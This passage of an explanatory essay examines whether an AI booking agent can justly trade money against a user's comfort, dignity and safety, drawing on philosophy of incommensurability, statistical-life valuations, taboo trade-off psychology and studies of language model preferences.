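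Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses a chain of small steps to argue from easy comparisons to hard ones. Chang's example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo through a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last. The journeys can form a similar chain. When the coach saves only €1, the train is clearly better, so the two are comparable. The saving then grows by €1 at a time until it reaches €90. Chang claims that, between two very different things, a small change in one respect cannot turn comparability into incomparability. If so, the journeys are still comparable at €90. But the small-improvement argument has ruled out the train being better, worse or equally good. Chang concludes that there must be a fourth relation, and calls such options "on a par".

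The weak point is the claim about small changes. Someone who believes in incomparability thinks that the options stop being comparable somewhere along the chain, and *Parity and Comparability* objects that Chang may be assuming the very thing in dispute. Arguments that proceed by tiny steps are also unreliable, since a similar one would prove that no man ever goes bald. The easy cases are much more convincing than the chain. They are enough to defeat a rule that an agent must never compare comfort with money, but not enough to show that the coach and the train are on a par.

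Parity is closely related to Derek Parfit's idea that some things are only imprecisely equal. Chang explains in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* that Parfit gave up the assumption that units of value can always measure the differences between ranked things. Parity also requires giving up the assumption that better, worse and equal are the only possible rankings.

Wlodek Rabinowicz's analysis makes parity easier to apply. One option is better than another if people are rationally required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if preferring either is rationally permissible. If the coach and the train are on a par in this sense, two users with the same hip and the same income could disagree without either making a mistake, so an agent that knew everything about both journeys would still need to know which one its user preferred.

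### Goods that people refuse to price

A user may refuse to put a price on a good even when they don't find the choice hard. Some philosophers think this refusal is part of what makes the good what it is, which they call constitutive incommensurability. Raz, for example, holds that only people who regard companionship and money as incommensurable are capable of companionship, but he does not think people who lack this belief are mistaken.

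People often move away from their friends for a better-paid job, and Raz needs to explain why nobody is indignant. He answers that accepting cash for not seeing a friend has a symbolic meaning that accepting a job does not. A job is one part of a life that also includes friends, and people may balance the parts differently. *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (Chang, 2001) gives a similar example about safety. Many people who would refuse a lump sum to breathe in a known carcinogen will accept a higher wage in a workplace that exposes them to it.

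The coach journey is more like the job than like the lump sum. A passenger who takes the coach buys a whole journey, and a stranger's help in the toilet is one unwelcome part of it. An agent that weighs that part alone against €90 turns an indirect exchange into a direct one. This would explain how a user could accept the coach but still object to the agent's calculation.

Chang nevertheless rejects Raz's account of friendship. Someone choosing between a friendship and one dollar can surely judge the friendship to be worth more and still be capable of friendship. Chang also imagines someone who has never thought about whether friendship and money are comparable. If that person decides on reflection that the two are comparable, it would be strange to conclude that none of their past friendships were really friendships.

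Chang also objects that incomparability favours neither friendship nor money, so believing that they are incomparable can't express a special regard for friends. When people call a great performance "incomparable", they mean that it is vastly better than the rest, and Chang suspects that Raz's argument draws its appeal from this looser sense. A person could hold that friendship is far better than money and refuse to sell it for that reason.

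Raz could reply that if friendship were simply better than money, people should be glad to buy friends, and they are not. Chang answers that friendship takes time and mutual care, so nobody can simply buy it. If such a trade were possible, a lonely person with a yacht might well give it up for a life with a friend in it. Raz concedes that people might refuse to buy friends because they rank avoiding a direct exchange first, having the friendship second and having the money third. He doubts only that people actually value friendship this way.

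These objections count heavily against the claim about belief, but not against the indignation itself. Chang grants for the sake of argument that refusing the offer and resenting it are part of friendship. An agent has reason to avoid the offensive exchange even if the theory behind the offence is wrong.

Elizabeth Anderson starts from the different ways people value things. Their love for their mothers differs in kind, not in amount, from their love for their friends. If someone could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship, Anderson thinks they would ask what they owe to each person rather than weigh one against the other. She distinguishes goods that have a weight, which people can add up, from goods that have a status, which calls for a certain kind of treatment. She holds that two goods are incommensurable if there is no good reason to compare their overall value.

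Chang replies that a comparison needs no common scale. A friendship is better than a stick of bubble gum, although no unit measures both. Comparing two things also doesn't commit anyone to producing as much value as possible. Comparisons that look pointless in the abstract can become useful, as when a judge has to rank a bad poem against subway graffiti because both are entered for a youth art prize. An agent choosing between two tickets is in much the same position.

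This reply is effective against the claim that dignity and money are incomparable, but much less so against the idea that dignity has a status, which Chang calls interesting as a thesis about practical reason. An exchange rate requires a common scale, and Chang's defence of comparison does not provide one. An agent could rank the train above the coach because of what it owes the user, without putting a figure on dignity.

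Chang calls one good "emphatically better" than another if it is better and would remain better no matter how much of the other were added. Chang's friendship with a close friend, Eve, might be worth more than a million dollars, or any larger sum. But Chang also describes a slightly awkward acquaintance with a local butcher, which has some value but is not worth more than a million dollars' worth of consumer goods. The ranking therefore depends on how much of the higher good is at stake, as well as on what kind of good it is.

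### Whether dignity fits better than comfort

Comfort does not fit the constitutive pattern. A passenger who would give up legroom for €20 is just as able to enjoy it, and no social practice depends on refusing to sell comfort. Choices involving discomfort can be hard, like the one between the coach and the train, but that is because the options are difficult to compare, not because comparing them is insulting.

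Dignity is a better candidate because it depends partly on how people regard each other. Putting any price on someone's bodily privacy may itself be disrespectful. The belief that matters would then be that of whoever handles the user's affairs, including the agent's designers. This differs from Raz's account, in which the friend holds the belief. It also avoids one of Chang's objections, because a user who has never thought about the philosophy of value still has dignity.

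Yet people trade small amounts of dignity all the time. They sleep in hostel dormitories, share changing rooms and give their date of birth aloud at a busy counter, often to save a little money, and they don't usually feel that they have sold their standing as a person. Chang's butcher example suggests a way to describe this. A user might find a stranger's help in the toilet emphatically worse than any saving, but the busy counter only a minor nuisance. A designer who labelled all dignity as beyond price would therefore misdescribe most of the cases an agent meets.

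Safety falls between the two. Chang's workplace example suggests that many people would refuse a cash offer for their health but accept risks as part of a job. They also take small risks to save money on most days. Economists have used this behaviour to put a monetary value on the risk of death.

### What governments pay to prevent a death

Everyday purchases are the most obvious objection to the claim that these values have no exchange rate. People buy less comfortable seats because they are cheaper. The US Department of Transportation publishes official values for travel time and for a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that can be expected to prevent one death.

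The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) explains the value of a statistical life using the example of a person who would pay $1,000 to cut their annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 people each paid that much, they would spend $10 million in total and could expect one fewer death among them. The value of a statistical life is that $10 million, or $1,000 ÷ 0.0001. It is based on what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk, not on a price anyone has put on a particular person's life.

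Economists mostly study wages to find out what people would really pay for safety. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than otherwise similar safer ones, and economists use the difference to estimate how much money workers require to accept the extra risk. The department averaged nine such studies to reach $9.1 million for 2012. Estimates varied widely, and the department left out two, of about $22 million and $36 million, as implausibly high.

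The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a page updated in March 2026, currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Suppose an American coach saves $90 compared with the train but raises the passenger's risk of death by 1 in a million. At that rate, the added risk is valued at $14.20, so the saving outweighs it. If the added risk is 1 in 100,000, it is valued at $142, and the train is better even before considering comfort. The saving and the risk balance at about 1 in 158,000. An agent using this method would also need values for injuries, which are far more likely than death after a fall at a coach stop.

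US agencies disagree in 2026 about how far to use such figures. As a matter of policy, the Department of Transportation still applies one value to everybody, regardless of age, income or disability, whereas the language models' price for an hour of waiting followed the average income of the user's country. The Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value a child's life at twice an adult's, but PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the commission returned to a single value in February 2026.

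Another method counts years of life instead of lives. Solum (2026), in *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*, relays economist W. Kip Viscusi's estimate of $600,000 to $800,000 a year. An agent that applied the same sum to every expected year would spend less to protect an 80-year-old than a 30-year-old, and wage data can't determine whether it should.

The Environmental Protection Agency has gone further and stopped putting money values on the health benefits of reducing two major air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. Its stated reason is uncertainty, not a belief that life is beyond price. In its analysis of a rule on gas turbines, EPA (2026) argues that earlier figures gave "a false sense of precision" and plans to resume valuing these benefits once it trusts its models. A spokesperson told reporters that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" the effects on health,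 according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026).

Economists at the research institute Resources for the Future object that the agency still counts the costs to industry in dollars, although those are uncertain too. Their paper *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* warns that an analysis with numbers on only one side will favour weaker rules. In November 2026 the institute published its own estimates for the repeal of greenhouse gas standards. For power plants, *Losing the Endangerment Finding* values the lost health benefits at more than twice the agency's estimate of the savings. An agent that reports "€90 saved" but gives no figure for the night at the empty stop could produce the same imbalance, even if its designers omitted the figure out of respect.

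### Why a price paid does not measure worth

The official figure shows that people can trade small risks for money in a fairly orderly way. This is evidence against the view that safety and money cannot be compared at all, but only weak evidence that safety has a single right price.

The figure applies only to small changes in risk. The Department of Transportation warns that the calculation fails when the payment becomes a substantial part of someone's income. A worker who accepts $1,420 for an added risk of 1 in 10,000 would not accept $14.2 million for certain death. Prices also depend on what people can afford. The official value rose from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025 because prices and real incomes rose, which doesn't mean that lives matter more than they did. Similarly, if a user takes the coach because they have €50 left until payday, their choice is little evidence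 of how much they value dignity.

The department notes that workers and consumers may also believe a danger is much larger or smaller than it is. Their choices then do not show what they would accept if they knew the true risk.

Better data would still leave another problem, because a purchase shows which option someone took, not that they thought it better. If the coach and the train are on a par, or incomparable, the user may reasonably take either. Ten coach bookings in a row could mean that the coach suits them better, or that they once had to pick one and stuck with it. An agent that infers an exact exchange rate from those bookings is assuming that one exists.

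### When an agent may calculate

Full comparability and the epistemic view both allow an agent to calculate in every case. On either view, there is a correct ranking of the coach and the train, and the agent's estimate may be closer to it than the user's guess. The agent would still have to be honest about its margin of error, which for the journey home might be so wide that either option could be the better one.

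Under vagueness, parity or incomparability, an agent can calculate the right choice only where one option is clearly better. For the user described earlier, it could book the train when the coach saves €10 and the coach when it saves €400. At €90 it could work out that the choice falls in the unsettled range, but it could not settle the choice by further calculation. The three positions differ about which choice is then justified. If the options are on a par, or incomparable in Raz's sense, either journey is justified. If "better" is vague, it may be equally vague which choice is justified. Chang is stricter than Raz and thinks that truly incomparable options would allow no justified choice, which is one reason she argues so hard that there are none. Several algorithms can handle such a range without reducing it to one number.

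Under emphatic superiority, options can be compared, but no amount of money makes up for some losses. If no saving could make the coach acceptable to a particular user, the agent can rank the train first without working out an exchange rate.

Only the constitutive views rule out the calculation itself, and only for a limited set of goods. Under Raz's account, an agent could not put a direct price on a relationship for a user who takes part in it, but the same user could accept a package that meant losing some time with a friend. Under Anderson's, an agent could not put dignity and money on one scale. Chang's objections make both accounts hard to accept as theories of value, but whether an agent should respect a user who believes one of them is a separate question. Even an agent that followed them strictly could compare fares to choose between two trains with the same booked assistance.

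## How people react when such values are priced

The user with the healing hip might agree with Chang that €90 can be compared with a stranger's help in the toilet, but still be furious with an agent that compares them. Psychologists have studied this anger since the 1990s, usually by describing a trade-off to people and asking how much it offends them. They have since done the same with trade-offs that machines make.

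### Four ways to run a relationship

Difficulty alone doesn't make people angry. Shoppers may find it hard to compare apples with oranges, but nobody is ashamed of choosing between them. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, trace the offence to the relationships between the people involved. Fiske had proposed that people organise their dealings with each other by four basic schemes. Each scheme permits a different kind of comparison, as the question of who fetches a hip patient from hospital can illustrate:

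| Scheme | What people can compare | Who fetches the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | Only who belongs and who does not | Whoever in the family is free, and nobody keeps count |
| Authority ranking | Who or what comes first | The person whom the head of the family sends |
| Equality matching | How far two sides are from being even | The son, because the daughter went last time |
| Market pricing | Ratios, so that very different things can have a price | A taxi driver, for the fare |

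People can usually make trade-offs within one of the four schemes. But no fifth scheme sets an exchange rate between them, and people regard attempts to work one out as illegitimate. If the patient's daughter offers to drive, an agent could value her three hours at her hourly wage, add the petrol and recommend the coach. The calculation might be correct, but the agent would be treating the daughter as a supplier.

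Fiske and Tetlock hold that people usually react worst when someone applies market pricing to a communal relationship, and that the reverse bothers them much less. A taxi driver who drives a patient for free breaks the rules of the trade, but most people would call it kind.

Cultures differ in which scheme governs what, so the theory can't predict offence very well by itself. A designer would already have to know, for example, that a user regards help with washing as a family matter. The 1997 article also relied more on theory, earlier observations and pilot data than on finished experiments.

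Like the constitutive accounts of value, the theory implies that putting a price on dignity will offend people more than putting a price on comfort. It also suggests that how people react to a price on safety depends on who sets it. People who accept a small risk to save themselves money might resent the same calculation from someone who is supposed to look after them.

Officials have to make taboo trade-offs anyway, because money and organs are scarce. Fiske and Tetlock describe how officials avoid blame by keeping areas of life separate, obscuring the trade-off, putting it off or passing it to someone else. An agent that hands back every choice involving dignity could also be passing on the trade-off to avoid blame. Fiske and Tetlock expected that reasoning honestly and openly about the trade-off would be the least effective way to avoid censure, which is a problem for anyone who wants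 an agent to be transparent.

### Outrage at what money can buy

Tetlock and colleagues measured the anger of 127 students recruited from American campus political groups between 1991 and 1994. The students judged 14 things that someone might pay for. Five were routine: house cleaning, a house, food, a doctor's care and a lawyer's defence. The other nine were taboo, including organs for transplant, votes, the right to adopt an orphan and a substitute to serve one's prison sentence.

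For each deal, the students rated on seven-point scales whether they would ban it, how angry and upset it made them, and how cruel or crazy they thought someone who would permit it. They also rated whether being asked for their views on the subject would insult them. The researchers combined answers like these into one measure of outrage, which averaged 4.48 for taboo trade-offs and 2.68 for routine ones.

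Reactions differed greatly by political view. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all objected strongly to the taboo deals, while libertarians hardly reacted, though that last finding rests on only 12 people. Socialists were also more offended than the other groups by routine purchases, and liberals objected more than conservatives to paying for doctors and lawyers. An agent therefore can't rely on a general list of what is safe to price.

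The libertarians also expressed outrage in their written comments, mostly at "moral busy bodies" who invent harms to third parties to justify restrictions. A user with similar views might be angrier at an agent that refuses to consider the coach on the ground that privacy is not for sale than at one that weighs privacy against €90.

Tetlock and colleagues also asked the students to volunteer for a campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half the students received the request before judging the 14 deals and half afterwards. Average willingness to volunteer was higher among those asked afterwards, both for liberals (5.68, compared with 4.35) and for conservatives (5.46, compared with 4.48). The order made no difference to libertarians or socialists.

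The researchers call this response moral cleansing. They think that merely contemplating a taboo trade-off makes people feel tainted, so they want to reaffirm their values. They concede that reading about such deals may instead have made the political threat seem more real. If the first explanation is right, a user might feel tainted just by reading an agent's calculations about their dignity, even if the agent then booked the train.

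### An administrator who thinks too long

Their second experiment varied how a decision-maker reached a decision. The 228 participants read about Robert, who runs health care management at a hospital. In the taboo version, he could pay $1 million for a liver transplant that would save a five-year-old called Johnny, or spend the money on equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. In the tragic version, he had one liver and two dying boys. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it only after long thought. Participants then rated the decision and said how they felt about it. Average outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows:

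| Robert's decision | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo: keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Tragic: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

In the taboo version, the decision mattered most. Outrage averaged 5.41 when Robert kept the money and 2.45 when he saved the boy. Thinking for a long time also raised outrage, from 3.23 to 4.48 across both decisions. In the tragic version, thinking for a long time lowered outrage from 4.37 to 3.18, and it hardly mattered which boy he saved.

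When Robert made the choice people wanted and saved Johnny, hesitating first more than doubled participants' outrage. Hesitation made little difference when he kept the money. Participants presumably took it as a sign that the million dollars had tempted him.

In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner propose that a sacred value can make a decision easier, because people refuse to trade it at all. In their two experiments, difficulty and negative emotion followed different patterns across taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs, so a choice can be upsetting without being hard. This could explain why hesitation would look so bad, since someone who finds it hard to choose between a child and a budget may seem not to hold the value sacred.

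A direct replication of the experiment with Robert is hard to find. The experiment also varied speed and difficulty together, since the quick decision was always easy and the slow one always difficult. Participants may have objected to the time he took, the difficulty he felt, or both. The distinction matters for an agent, which might spend a minute comparing timetables without appearing to find the decision difficult.

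### What a visible calculation might do

Some AI products show users a summary of the model's reasoning. The experiment with Robert didn't involve such products, so its relevance to them is an inference.

Suppose the user with the healing hip opens the record of a train booking and finds three paragraphs in which the agent weighs €90 against a stranger's help in the toilet and finally chooses the train. The user may resent this more than a single line stating that they need booked assistance. But if they need the €90 for medicines, the choice is tragic, and a single line could look careless while the three paragraphs might reassure them. An agent that doesn't know how the user sees the choice can't tell which record would be better.

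The comparison with Robert is imperfect. A long pause in a person suggests temptation, but users may see a machine's pause as computing time. Participants also learned only that Robert had struggled, not what he was thinking. A written calculation gives users more to object to, including an actual price, but it also lets them correct a mistake.

An agent that hides the calculation has still priced the value, and a user who finds out later may also feel deceived. How much different wording could soften the reaction is a separate question.

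### How firm the refusals are

Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca wrote in 1997 about "protected values", which people refuse to compromise regardless of the consequences. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) explain in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* that such values stem from moral rules like "tell the truth" and "do no harm". If people literally refuse any compromise, no saving could be large enough to change their minds, and it would be pointless for an agent to look for one.

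Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) tested such refusals with real money in *The price of your soul*. They gave 43 adults 62 pairs of opposing statements, on topics ranging from whether they preferred Coke or Pepsi to whether they were willing to kill an innocent person. Participants chose one statement from each pair, and could then either name a price between $1 and $100 for signing a document that stated the opposite or refuse to sell.

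For each answer on sale, the participant rolled dice to get a number up to 100. If the number was higher than their price, they sold the answer for that amount. People do best under this rule by naming the lowest sum they would accept, because asking for more can't increase what they receive and can lose them the sale.

On average, participants put a price on 58.6% of their answers, but individuals ranged from 8.1% to 100%. Most responses were either a price of $1 or a refusal. When 28 participants repeated the choices 6 to 14 months later, 96.4% of the values they had refused to sell were unchanged. They gave right and wrong as their reason for 73.2% of those choices, compared with 27.8% for the values they were willing to sell.

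Brain scans of 32 participants were consistent with the auction results. Statements that people later refused to sell produced more activity in areas that earlier research had linked to moral judgement and to recalling rules. Berns and colleagues conclude that people recall a sacred value as a rule instead of working out its costs and benefits. The scans are weaker evidence than the auction because these areas also have other functions.

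The auction had its own weakness in that the stakes were low. Participants received the average over all their answers, so selling one of the 62 for the full $100 added only about $1.60 to their pay. Refusing to sell therefore cost them little, and the document did not bind those who sold to act on it. Berns and colleagues argue that a higher limit would have changed little, because prices became rarer towards $100, but someone who turns down $1.60 might still accept $10,000.

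In *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) point out that researchers have mostly studied sacred values where little was at stake. As the stakes rise, people have to give way because they "can't write blank checks" for every sacred cause, and they can't avoid putting implicit prices on their values. For example, a user who insists that privacy is not for sale when €90 is at stake might reconsider at €9,000.

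Yet a bigger offer can also make people refuse more firmly. Scientific American's *A Taboo Exchange*, by the psychologist Adam Waytz, describes studies by Jeremy Ginges and colleagues of Israelis and Palestinians who regarded compromise over disputed territory as unacceptable. When the researchers described a peace deal that included money, such as billions of dollars in American aid, participants on both sides expressed more outrage and more support for violent opposition. Their opposition decreased when the deal had the other side give up something it held sacred.

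Morteza Dehghani and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 75 Iranians about a deal to end Iran's nuclear programme. For half of the participants, the deal included a $40 billion payment to Iran. Those who held the programme sacred expected less support and more anger if the deal included the money, while the others tended to welcome it.

These findings are compatible with the argument about rising stakes. Participants who turn down $40 billion in a questionnaire give up no real money, unlike someone who turns down €9,000 that would pay the rent. The studies also concerned national land and policy, which may inspire more loyalty than a train passenger's privacy. Still, they give an agent a reason not to assume that a user who rejects a coach that saves €90 would be pleased to hear about one that saves €120.

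Some taboos weaken when people receive information rather than money. In *Sacred Values*, a survey experiment with 3,417 people in the United States, support for paying for human organs rose from 52% to 72% when the researchers explained how a price could ease the shortage. Organs were among the taboo goods in the students' list from the early 1990s, so what counts as taboo can evidently change, or at least differ between groups of Americans.

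Even when people name a sum, they may be expressing disapproval rather than stating a price. *What's bad is easy* compared several ways of asking about taboo trade-offs and found that people disapproved consistently however they were asked. It concluded that the sums they stated expressed an attitude more than an economic value. A user who demands €10,000 for accepting a stranger's help may mean "no". An agent would then be wrong to treat the figure as an exchange rate and accept such help whenever it saves the user more than €10,000.

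### When a machine does the weighing

The evidence mostly suggests that people don't forgive a machine for pricing things coldly, even though they don't expect it to have family feeling. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies in which either a person or a computer made a grave decision. Participants rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to decide. For life-and-death choices on the road, human drivers scored 4.33 and a computer program 2.80. For parole, a committee scored 3.42 and a computer 1.80.

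Good results helped only a little. In one story, a doctor or a computer orders risky surgery on an injured boy whose parents nobody can reach. When the boy died, the doctor scored 2.81 and the computer 1.91. In a separate study, in which the boy recovered, the computer still scored lower than the doctor, at 2.71 compared with 3.43.

Participants thought the computers had some ability to think but almost none to feel, and these perceptions statistically accounted for much of the aversion. Giving the computer an expressive voice and having it claim emotions did not make its role significantly more acceptable. A booking agent may therefore not become more acceptable to a user by saying it cares about their hip.

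Limiting the computer to advice seemed to work better. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the surgery, 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer and only 4 chose the computer alone. The other 32 chose the doctor alone, with no computer involved. The researchers call this study relatively inconclusive. For the journey home, the equivalent would be an agent that shows the user both tickets and lets them choose.

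A higher success rate also made participants more favorable to the computer, but only when they compared it directly with the doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% did. Other participants saw only one of the two, and a higher success rate made no significant difference to how acceptable they found it. Users of a booking agent are usually like this second group, because they don't see its record next to a human travel agent's.

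Bigman and Gray did not test everyday decisions, and they allow that people may dislike machines making other kinds of decisions too. Dietvorst and Bartels studied a wider range of decisions and a more specific reason for the dislike. They suspected that people expect an algorithm to maximise, which means choosing whatever scores best on some fixed measure and disregarding everything else, including whether the choice breaks a moral rule.

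They tested the expectation with seven decisions a health insurer makes, such as which customers should receive advertisements and which prescribed medicines to cover. For each decision, the 707 participants thought an algorithm was more likely than a human employee to maximise. The average difference was 0.83 points on a five-point scale.

Another 706 people imagined being customers of an insurer that was about to hand one of these decisions to an algorithm. On a scale from 1 (would not switch insurers) to 5 (would switch), their average answer was 1.81 for advertising and 3.38 for covering medicines. People were more willing to leave the more a decision touched on their sense of right and wrong, and also if they thought maximising was unacceptable for that decision.

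Dietvorst and Bartels then checked whether a human who maximises provokes the same reaction. They told 1,605 people that an insurer had found a new decision-maker for covering medicines, either an employee or an algorithm. Half of the participants also read that the company would train it to weigh only measurable costs and benefits. Among the 1,500 who passed the comprehension check, the average intention to switch was:

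| Decision-maker | No mention of training | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Human employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

When the employee was trained to maximise, objections rose by 0.56 points. The same training raised objections to the algorithm by only 0.17, presumably because participants already expected it to maximise. The training roughly halved the gap between employee and algorithm, from 0.81 to 0.42, but people still objected less to the trained employee than to any algorithm. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that people may trust even a trained employee to keep other considerations in mind.

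An insurer also has an interest in refusing expensive medicines, so customers might well assume that a machine which weighs costs and benefits puts the company's costs first. Users need not suspect this of an agent that works for them. But a program that books the lowest fare still maximises in the way people dislike. Dietvorst and Bartels consider whether an algorithm could maximise within moral limits, but doubt that anyone could specify all the relevant rules, because there are so many and people disagree about them.

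### Advice and rule-keeping in newer studies

Both sets of experiments predate the everyday use of chatbots, and familiarity with them could have changed people's minds since. Newer work finds much of the same distrust, though it varies with what the machine is doing.

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, studied machines that give moral advice. A utilitarian adviser recommends whatever produces the best total result, even if that harms someone. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, participants expected AI to reason this way and trusted it less for doing so. Medical Economics reports that they trusted advisers who kept to moral rules more, whether human or AI, especially where the harm was direct.

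A study described in PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* complicates this. In minor matters, participants tended to find a warm chatbot more trustworthy. In grave ones, they credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency, particularly when it recommended a utilitarian choice such as harming one person to save several. The studies don't strictly conflict, because people can credit a chatbot with moral agency without trusting its advice. The grave cases were also tragic trade-offs, since they set lives against lives, and people approved of careful weighing in Robert's tragic case too. The study therefore doesn't show how participants would react to a chatbot that sounded just as competent but weighed a life against money.

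People are much more comfortable with AI that enforces a rule somebody else has made. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies that described companies with either an AI or a human in charge of enforcing ethical standards. In one study, 299 people gave a bank an average rating of 5.24 out of 7 if it used an AI and 4.21 if it used a human. They were less suspicious that the AI had ulterior motives, such as protecting profits.

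The final study compared enforcing rules with making them. The 302 participants rated, from 0 to 100, whether a human or an AI would bring about more ethical treatment of a clothing company's workers, with higher numbers favouring the AI. The average was 46.89 when the job was to enforce outside standards the company had already committed to, and 34.47 when the job was to decide what the standards should be. Both figures are below the midpoint, so on average people preferred the human for both jobs, though much less strongly for enforcement.

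For the journey home, this suggests that a user may more readily accept an agent that follows the user's own rule, such as never to book a trip on which strangers would have to help them, than one that decides how much their privacy is worth. The advantage could disappear if the agent seemed to serve someone else. When Nyilasy and colleagues told participants that the AI had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines, participants' average intention to buy the company's shoes fell from 4.85 to 3.49. A user who learned that the agent's maker earns a commission on coach tickets might react similarly.

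### Whose money and whose body

In nearly all of these studies, participants judged a choice that someone else made about other people. Robert spent the hospital's money, the insurer decided about its customers, and the computer chose surgery for a child. None of the studies of machines examined an agent that saved its user's money at the expense of that user's comfort, dignity or safety. The people in the auction priced their own values, but no agent set the prices for them. Shimizu and colleagues came closer by asking people to imagine being the user and judge purchases, but those purchases were clothes and hotel rooms.

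The user may be less outraged than an onlooker. They chose the agent and keep the saving, so they have less reason to suspect greed. Tetlock and colleagues also think that outrage partly serves to defend a community's standards in front of others, and a ticket purchase is usually private. But they think it also serves to reassure people of their own worth, which would matter just as much in private. A user might even be more offended than an onlooker, because the agent has put a price on the user's own body.

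The existing experiments apply more directly when an agent acts for a family. If a son tells an agent to get his father home cheaply, he saves the €90, but his father needs a stranger's help in the toilet. The daughter who hears about it afterwards is in much the same position as the participants who read about Robert.

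## Calculating without a single exchange rate

Most trade-offs an agent faces won't offend anyone. But the agent still has to make them for users who have no exact exchange rate between money and discomfort, and the usual methods of calculation work poorly for them.

### A weighted sum and a shortlist

One standard method is the weighted sum, which gives each consideration a weight and adds up the results. Suppose for now that the coach and the train differ only in price and time. If the coach saves S euros and takes h extra hours, and w is the number of euros that makes up for one uncomfortable hour, the coach's advantage is

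D = S − w × h.

For the journey home, D = 90 − 5w, so the coach is better if w is below €18, the train is better if it is above €18, and they tie at exactly €18.

Self-driving cars plan their movements in much the same way. Wang (2026) explains in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the planning software combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into a single number, and engineers set the weights by trying them out in test scenarios. Nobody claims these weights are a defensible judgement about who should bear which risks.

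The other method needs no weights. It discards an option if some alternative is better in at least one respect and no worse in any other. A €60 coach that takes ten hours drops out because the €45 coach is cheaper and faster. Economists call the remaining options the Pareto frontier. Wang describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donor livers between regions. They identified the rules on the frontier for deaths, regional fairness and transport distance, and left the final choice to policymakers.

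An agent that has to buy a ticket must choose one option from its shortlist. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that picking one option from the frontier always requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human decision.

### Why neither method finds a hard choice

Wang argues that neither method can tell a hard choice from a tie or a clear preference, and calls this the identification problem. A weighted sum turns each option into a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so the sum cannot represent incommensurable options. If the agent uses €18 an hour and finds a tie, a €5 voucher for the coach would make it choose the coach. A user facing a hard choice would still be torn, as in the small-improvement argument.

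The shortlist fails in a different way, because it keeps both journeys whether the choice between them is hard or easy. Wang's example of an easy choice is between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both options stay on the frontier because each is better than the other in one respect. Two journeys that a user likes exactly equally would also both stay.

Measuring how undecided a model is does not help either. If it picks the coach in half of its runs, it may lack information, regard the journeys as equally good or be facing a hard choice. The prices that Cedro and colleagues measured are ambiguous in the same way, because they defined a price as the sum a model would accept half the time.

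The argument is sound for these two methods. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) also lists outranking methods, which compare options in pairs against a set of criteria, and some of these can return "incomparable". Wang's conclusion therefore holds for agents built to find the best-scoring option, but not for all decision software.

### Whether language models escape the problem

Unlike a weighted sum, a language model can generate an explanation of why a choice is hard. Wang argues that this doesn't solve the problem, for two reasons. First, a language model predicts the words a decision-maker might produce without weighing the user's actual objectives, so it isn't really choosing. Second, even if researchers treat models as decision-makers, no study has shown that the models can identify incommensurable options. The studies Wang reviews mostly assume that a model either prefers one option or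 is indifferent.

The first reason does little to help a user whose agent has just bought a coach ticket, because the booking settles the choice whatever happened inside the model. The second is stronger, and newer work partly supports it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, one of which is that any two options are either ranked or tied. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that most models came close to satisfying that axiom. But a model that always chooses may be picking arbitrarily rather than following a ranking. The same paper found that an option's position influenced models' choices when the options were nearly identical.

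Other results suggest that models have more than one preference ordering. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied seven models on four tasks. A mixture of several orderings often explained the models' inconsistent choices better than one ordering with random errors. Such a model might favour saving money on one run and comfort on the next. This is similar to having several exchange rates, but a model can switch between them without detecting that they conflict.

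Models also seem to reason less well when rankings have gaps or ties. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to select solutions to problems such as matching people with partners. They often said they were aiming for a solution with one property but chose one with another, and did so more often when the preferences were incomplete or tied.

Wang goes too far in saying that behaviour can't clearly separate incommensurability from equality. If a model answers "neither is better", a researcher could cut the coach fare by €5 and ask again. If the journeys had been equally good, the model should now choose the coach. If it still answered "neither", that would count against a tie, though the model might simply lack information. A language model also need not detect hard choices by itself, because it can run another program designed to detect them.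 The evidence so far supports the narrower claim that nobody has shown language models to detect hard choices reliably.

### Three harms

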